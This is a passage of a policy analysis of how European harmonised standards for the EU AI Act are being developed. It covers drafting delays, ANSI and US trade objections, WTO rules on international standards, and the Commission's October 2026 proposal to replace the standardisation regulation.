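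The schedule slipped even after the measures took effect. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the first part of the trustworthiness framework would go to enquiry on 23 January 2026, but it went four months later. The risk management project began in April 2024, according to DIN. The drafters had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on comments, and finished the text in December 2025. ETUC reported that they then sent it to the Commission for assessment. The enquiry did not begin until May 2026.

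In 2024 the JRC blamed the delays on the difficulty of agreeing on what the new standards should cover, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees. A year later, according to ETUC, Commission officials told JTC 21's plenary that the main problem was a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be true. The datasets project was still asking for more contributions in late 2025, although it serves one of the most technical articles in the Act.

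Adopting a finished text is clearly faster, if the years SC 42 spent writing it are not counted. ISO/IEC 42001 went from the start of its European enquiry to a valid Estonian standard in less than five months, but it cannot meet the Commission's request. Joint development has not been obviously quicker than European drafting. The enquiries on the jointly developed ISO/IEC 24970 and the European-drafted EN 18286 closed within three weeks of each other in early 2026. By June, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and EN 18286 had passed its final vote. Most of the delay to the European-only texts seems to have come earlier, in agreeing on scope, drafting and satisfying the Commission.

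The European Union acknowledged in the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome for companies than expected. The unfinished standards also limit EN 18286, the only finished one, because it relies on a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The standard for that system, prEN 18228, is unfinished and requires parts of prEN 18229-1, which is also unfinished.

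## What ANSI and the US government ask for, and the European replies

In September 2023, when work on the AI Act standards had barely begun, ANSI wrote to the Commission, which had asked for evidence on how Regulation 1025/2012 was working. ANSI complained about duplication and bottlenecks in European standardisation, objected to the role of HAS consultants and warned that the EU might exclude companies based elsewhere. It also asked the EU to recognise international standards bodies other than ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The letter does not mention AI, so applying these complaints to the AI Act is an inference.

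### Duplication and delay

An AI company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to do more work to meet EN 18286, and some of it is duplicated because the two standards overlap. The European Commission considered relying on ISO/IEC 42001. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had compared the standard with Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. It therefore ruled the standard unsuitable.

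This is a good reason not to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 alone, but a weaker one for writing a complete replacement, since JTC 21 reused some of the international text. A shorter European supplement might have saved certified companies some work, but it would have had to override ISO/IEC 42001 wherever the two differed on risk.

European industry shares ANSI's concern about bottlenecks. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Google, blamed procedures that the Commission introduced after the *James Elliott* judgment for "significant delays and obstacles" in citing standards (*Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system*, 2024). But European business did not agree on the remedy. BusinessEurope (2023), the employers' confederation, answered the same call for evidence as ANSI and thought revising the Regulation was unnecessary despite "some of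 the existing inefficiencies".

ANSI's objection to HAS consultants has little direct relevance to the AI Act, because the Commission's own staff assess the standards for the Act. The Commission told the Ombudsman that rejections and further revisions were common when it relied on outside consultants. It now expects officials who attend drafting meetings to spot problems earlier, but the change has not ended the delays. It also gives the Commission more influence over the standards than it had through consultants, because the same unit of the AI Office both advises JTC 21 and helps judge the results.

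### Who gets to take part

ANSI had some reason to worry about exclusion, because Regulation 2022/2480 had recently taken away companies' votes on requested standards at ETSI. But American companies can still take part in JTC 21 through their European subsidiaries, and some European critics think large technology companies have too much influence there.

Corporate Europe Observatory has pressed this complaint since at least December 2024, when it asked the European Commission how a process without public minutes or a list of participants could be democratic. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standardisation and pointed to the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. But under that code, participants who use information from a meeting generally may not reveal who else was there, or who those people work for, without consent.

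In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would keep out companies that provide AI systems, and that JTC 21 needs their expertise. It also pointed out that Small Business Standards (SBS), an EU-funded group that represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This is some evidence against domination by large companies, but they could still supply most of the working group's experts.

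The two sides also disagreed about access to documents. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, and the Irish group Right to Know. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only once it has cited a standard, not to drafts or minutes. That reading is reasonable, but it means the public has no right to read a standard until it is too late to change it.

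The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

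Corporate Europe Observatory therefore lost on its main charge but won some support for more openness, which might also benefit ANSI. If CEN and CENELEC published the names of their experts' employers, it would be much easier to tell whether American companies have too little access to JTC 21 or too much influence over it.

### What ANSI has said about AI

ANSI's main statement on AI standards is a May 2024 letter responding to a draft plan for American engagement with AI standards worldwide, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. ANSI defended SC 42's work and discussed helping low- and middle-income countries take part in standards work (ANSI, 2024). Their participation would strengthen SC 42's claim to be international.

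The letter cites a standard on bias that SC 42 developed jointly with JTC 21, probably ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers how to treat unwanted bias in machine learning. ANSI thus presented the European committee as a partner. The example is fair, but it does not show that joint work can replace European standards, because JTC 21 is also writing its own bias standard, prEN 18283, to support the AI Act.

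In a slide presentation, ANSI (2022) described the Act as "driving EU-specific standards, collaborating with ISO/IEC", and the United States as focused on international standards. ANSI also credited American stakeholders with leading the formation of SC 42 and listed NIST, the National Security Agency and the Food and Drug Administration among the participants. To an American audience this shows successful leadership, but a European could take it as a reason to be wary of SC 42, even though the United States has only one vote there.

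In its comments on the US government's planned AI Action Plan, ANSI (2025) also recommended taking account of the "flexible approach" in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that lets organisations decide how to manage their risks. Providers of high-risk systems in Europe have less freedom, because the AI Act makes risk management a legal duty.

ANSI has said little about JTC 21 by name, and it addressed these comments on AI mainly to Americans. It did plan a second submission to the Commission in 2024, for a public consultation on Regulation 1025/2012. *EC Opens Public Consultation for European Standardization System Regulation* (2024) asked ANSI members for contributions by 28 June and said the response would build on ANSI's 2023 letter. But that consultation also concerned European standardisation in general. This evidence does not amount to an ANSI campaign against JTC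 21.

### What the US government wants

The US government has been more direct. For years, the US Trade Representative has complained in its annual reports on foreign trade barriers that the EU's approach makes it harder to sell products that follow international standards instead of European ones. This general complaint applies quite well to an American company whose ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give it the presumption of conformity.

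The EU-US joint statement of August 2025, which set out a framework for a trade deal, was more conciliatory. In it, the two sides promised more opportunities for technical cooperation between their standards organisations in sectors of interest to both. ANSI and the European standards bodies met that November.

The statement does not mention the AI Act or commit either side to adopting the other's AI standards. The two sides went further on cars, saying they intended to recognise each other's standards.

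The US government's support for international bodies is also conditional. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts on AI promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. ANSI defends SC 42 as a place where countries reach consensus, while the government seems more interested in whether the outcome suits American policy.

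American companies may have different priorities from ANSI and the US government. A large company with engineers on the German or Irish mirror committee can influence JTC 21 directly, so it may care less than ANSI does about where the drafting takes place. A small exporter without a European subsidiary has more to gain from a single international standard.

### The trade-law argument

The legal argument for international standards comes from the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under Article 2.4, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for achieving a legitimate objective. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so they probably fall under the agreement's Code of Good Practice for standards bodies. The code contains almost the same rule, and gives "an insufficient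 level of protection" as one example of when the exception applies.

No one outside Europe has to approve the use of this exception in advance. JTC 21 and the Commission make the first judgement. Another government can then object in the WTO's committee on technical barriers, or bring a dispute before a panel. ANSI can't bring a case and would have to persuade the US government to do so. Even then, the EU or the United States could prevent a final ruling by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019 as a result of the United States blocking appointments.

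The best guide to how a panel might apply the exception is a dispute over preserved sardines, which Peru won against the EU in 2002. The EU allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines, whereas an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The Appellate Body held that the complaining country had to show that the international standard was effective (able to achieve the EU's objectives) and appropriate (suitable for achieving them). Peru succeeded partly because the EU had not established that most European consumers associated "sardines" with that one species.

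The United States would find it harder to make this case for ISO/IEC 42001, which does not require a compliance strategy for the AI Act, or for ISO/IEC 23894, which contains no requirements. The Act's aims of protecting health and safety are clearly legitimate under the WTO agreement. Protecting fundamental rights is not on the agreement's list of legitimate objectives, but the list is open-ended.

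The exception therefore fits risk and quality management well, but it is less suited to technical methods, such as ways to record events or test a neural network. An engineer can use the same test whether the aim is to protect the company or the public. JTC 21 has broadly followed this distinction by developing several technical standards jointly with SC 42. Its separate logging standard, prEN 18229-1, would be easier to challenge than EN 18286, although the EU could argue that it covers duties ISO/IEC 24970 leaves out.

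It is also unclear how much of the AI Act the agreement covers. The agreement applies to products, which clearly include a medical device with AI inside. A hiring tool that runs on the provider's servers may count as a service instead, and services fall under different WTO rules.

European groups disagree about how much priority international standards should have. BusinessEurope favours putting them first, while the consumer group BEUC wants the Commission to be able to require that standards be drafted only within the European system. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), which BEUC wrote with the consumer organisation ANEC, calls the European system "ill-equipped" to deal with the risks AI poses to consumers and proposes amending the Regulation. BEUC's position makes sense if an international committee is unlikely to agree on European levels of protection. But applying such a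 rule to all AI standards would be harder to defend at the WTO than the present approach, because no one would have to assess whether a particular international text was good enough.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as international. Regulation 1025/2012 recognises only ISO, the IEC and the ITU as international standardisation bodies. A WTO committee decision of 2000 sets out principles, such as openness and consensus, without naming any organisations. ANSI's request for wider recognition fits that approach. Wider recognition would help US-based organisations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has members worldwide and writes its own AI standards. The European preference for ISO and the IEC also has a reasonable basis, since their members represent countries and each has one vote.

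Europeans also point out that the United States has no general policy of withdrawing national standards that conflict with international ones, whereas CEN's members must withdraw conflicting national standards when a European standard appears. ANSI defended the American approach when it revised the United States Standards Strategy in 2015, arguing that standards should be voluntary and respond to the market, and that no single system suits every sector. On that view, users should choose the standard that works for them, whichever organisation wrote it.

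This is a coherent defence of American practice, but it weakens the case for giving SC 42 priority in Europe. If an American company can prefer a national standard to an ISO one, it is hard to see why a European company shouldn't prefer EN 18286. ANSI could object more convincingly to the legal advantage that European standards have. A company gains the presumption of conformity in the EU only by following a cited European standard, whereas a voluntary American standard does not normally get special legal status just because an American body wrote it.

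### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012. Part of the proposal is close to what ANSI asked for three years earlier. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission would allow more use of outside technical specifications, subject to conditions and safeguards. It would also let other standards organisations contribute when work is urgent or highly specialised.

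Under the proposed revision of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission could even send standardisation requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a summary by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. The IEEE could receive requests if it met the conditions. But this would not necessarily help SC 42, because the Commission would have more alternatives to both ISO/IEC and European texts.

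The proposal also addresses complaints about delay. It sets clearer deadlines and would let companies use interim documents to support conformity until the full standard is finished. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The interim documents might be the most useful part for AI, since most of the standards are still drafts.

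ANSI would not gain a vote in CEN or CENELEC, and international standards would not automatically carry a presumption of conformity. The new duties on participation are meant to help small businesses, civil society, academics and public authorities, not companies based outside the EU. Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president, said Europe should set the rules "rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere". The Commission also wants the EU to coordinate better in international standardisation, while respecting WTO principles. If European countries voted together more often in SC 42, ANSI could find it harder to win ballots there.

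Standards organisations would have to publish a list of the stakeholders who work on each standard, which is part of what Corporate Europe Observatory wanted. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, welcomes the aims but calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies.

The proposal keeps common specifications as a fallback. The Commission had told the Ombudsman that it would reconsider using them for AI if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ notes that critics fear a parallel system, and that Omnibus IV, a separate EU legislative package, has a different procedure for adopting common specifications. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, warned that adopting them before the wider reform could cause fragmentation. It also said that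 an unresolved copyright problem affects whether they can be both freely accessible and compatible with international standards. For ANSI, common specifications could be worse than European standards, because the Commission would adopt them itself and American companies could not work on the text through a national committee.

The Commission wants to write the 2024 ruling on free access to harmonised standards into the Regulation and set up public repositories. This would help small companies that now have to buy the documents. But ISO and the IEC hold the copyright in their standards and sell them, so they may be less willing to let Europe adopt a text if citation means anyone can read it for free.

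The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it may come too late for the standards that companies need by December 2027.
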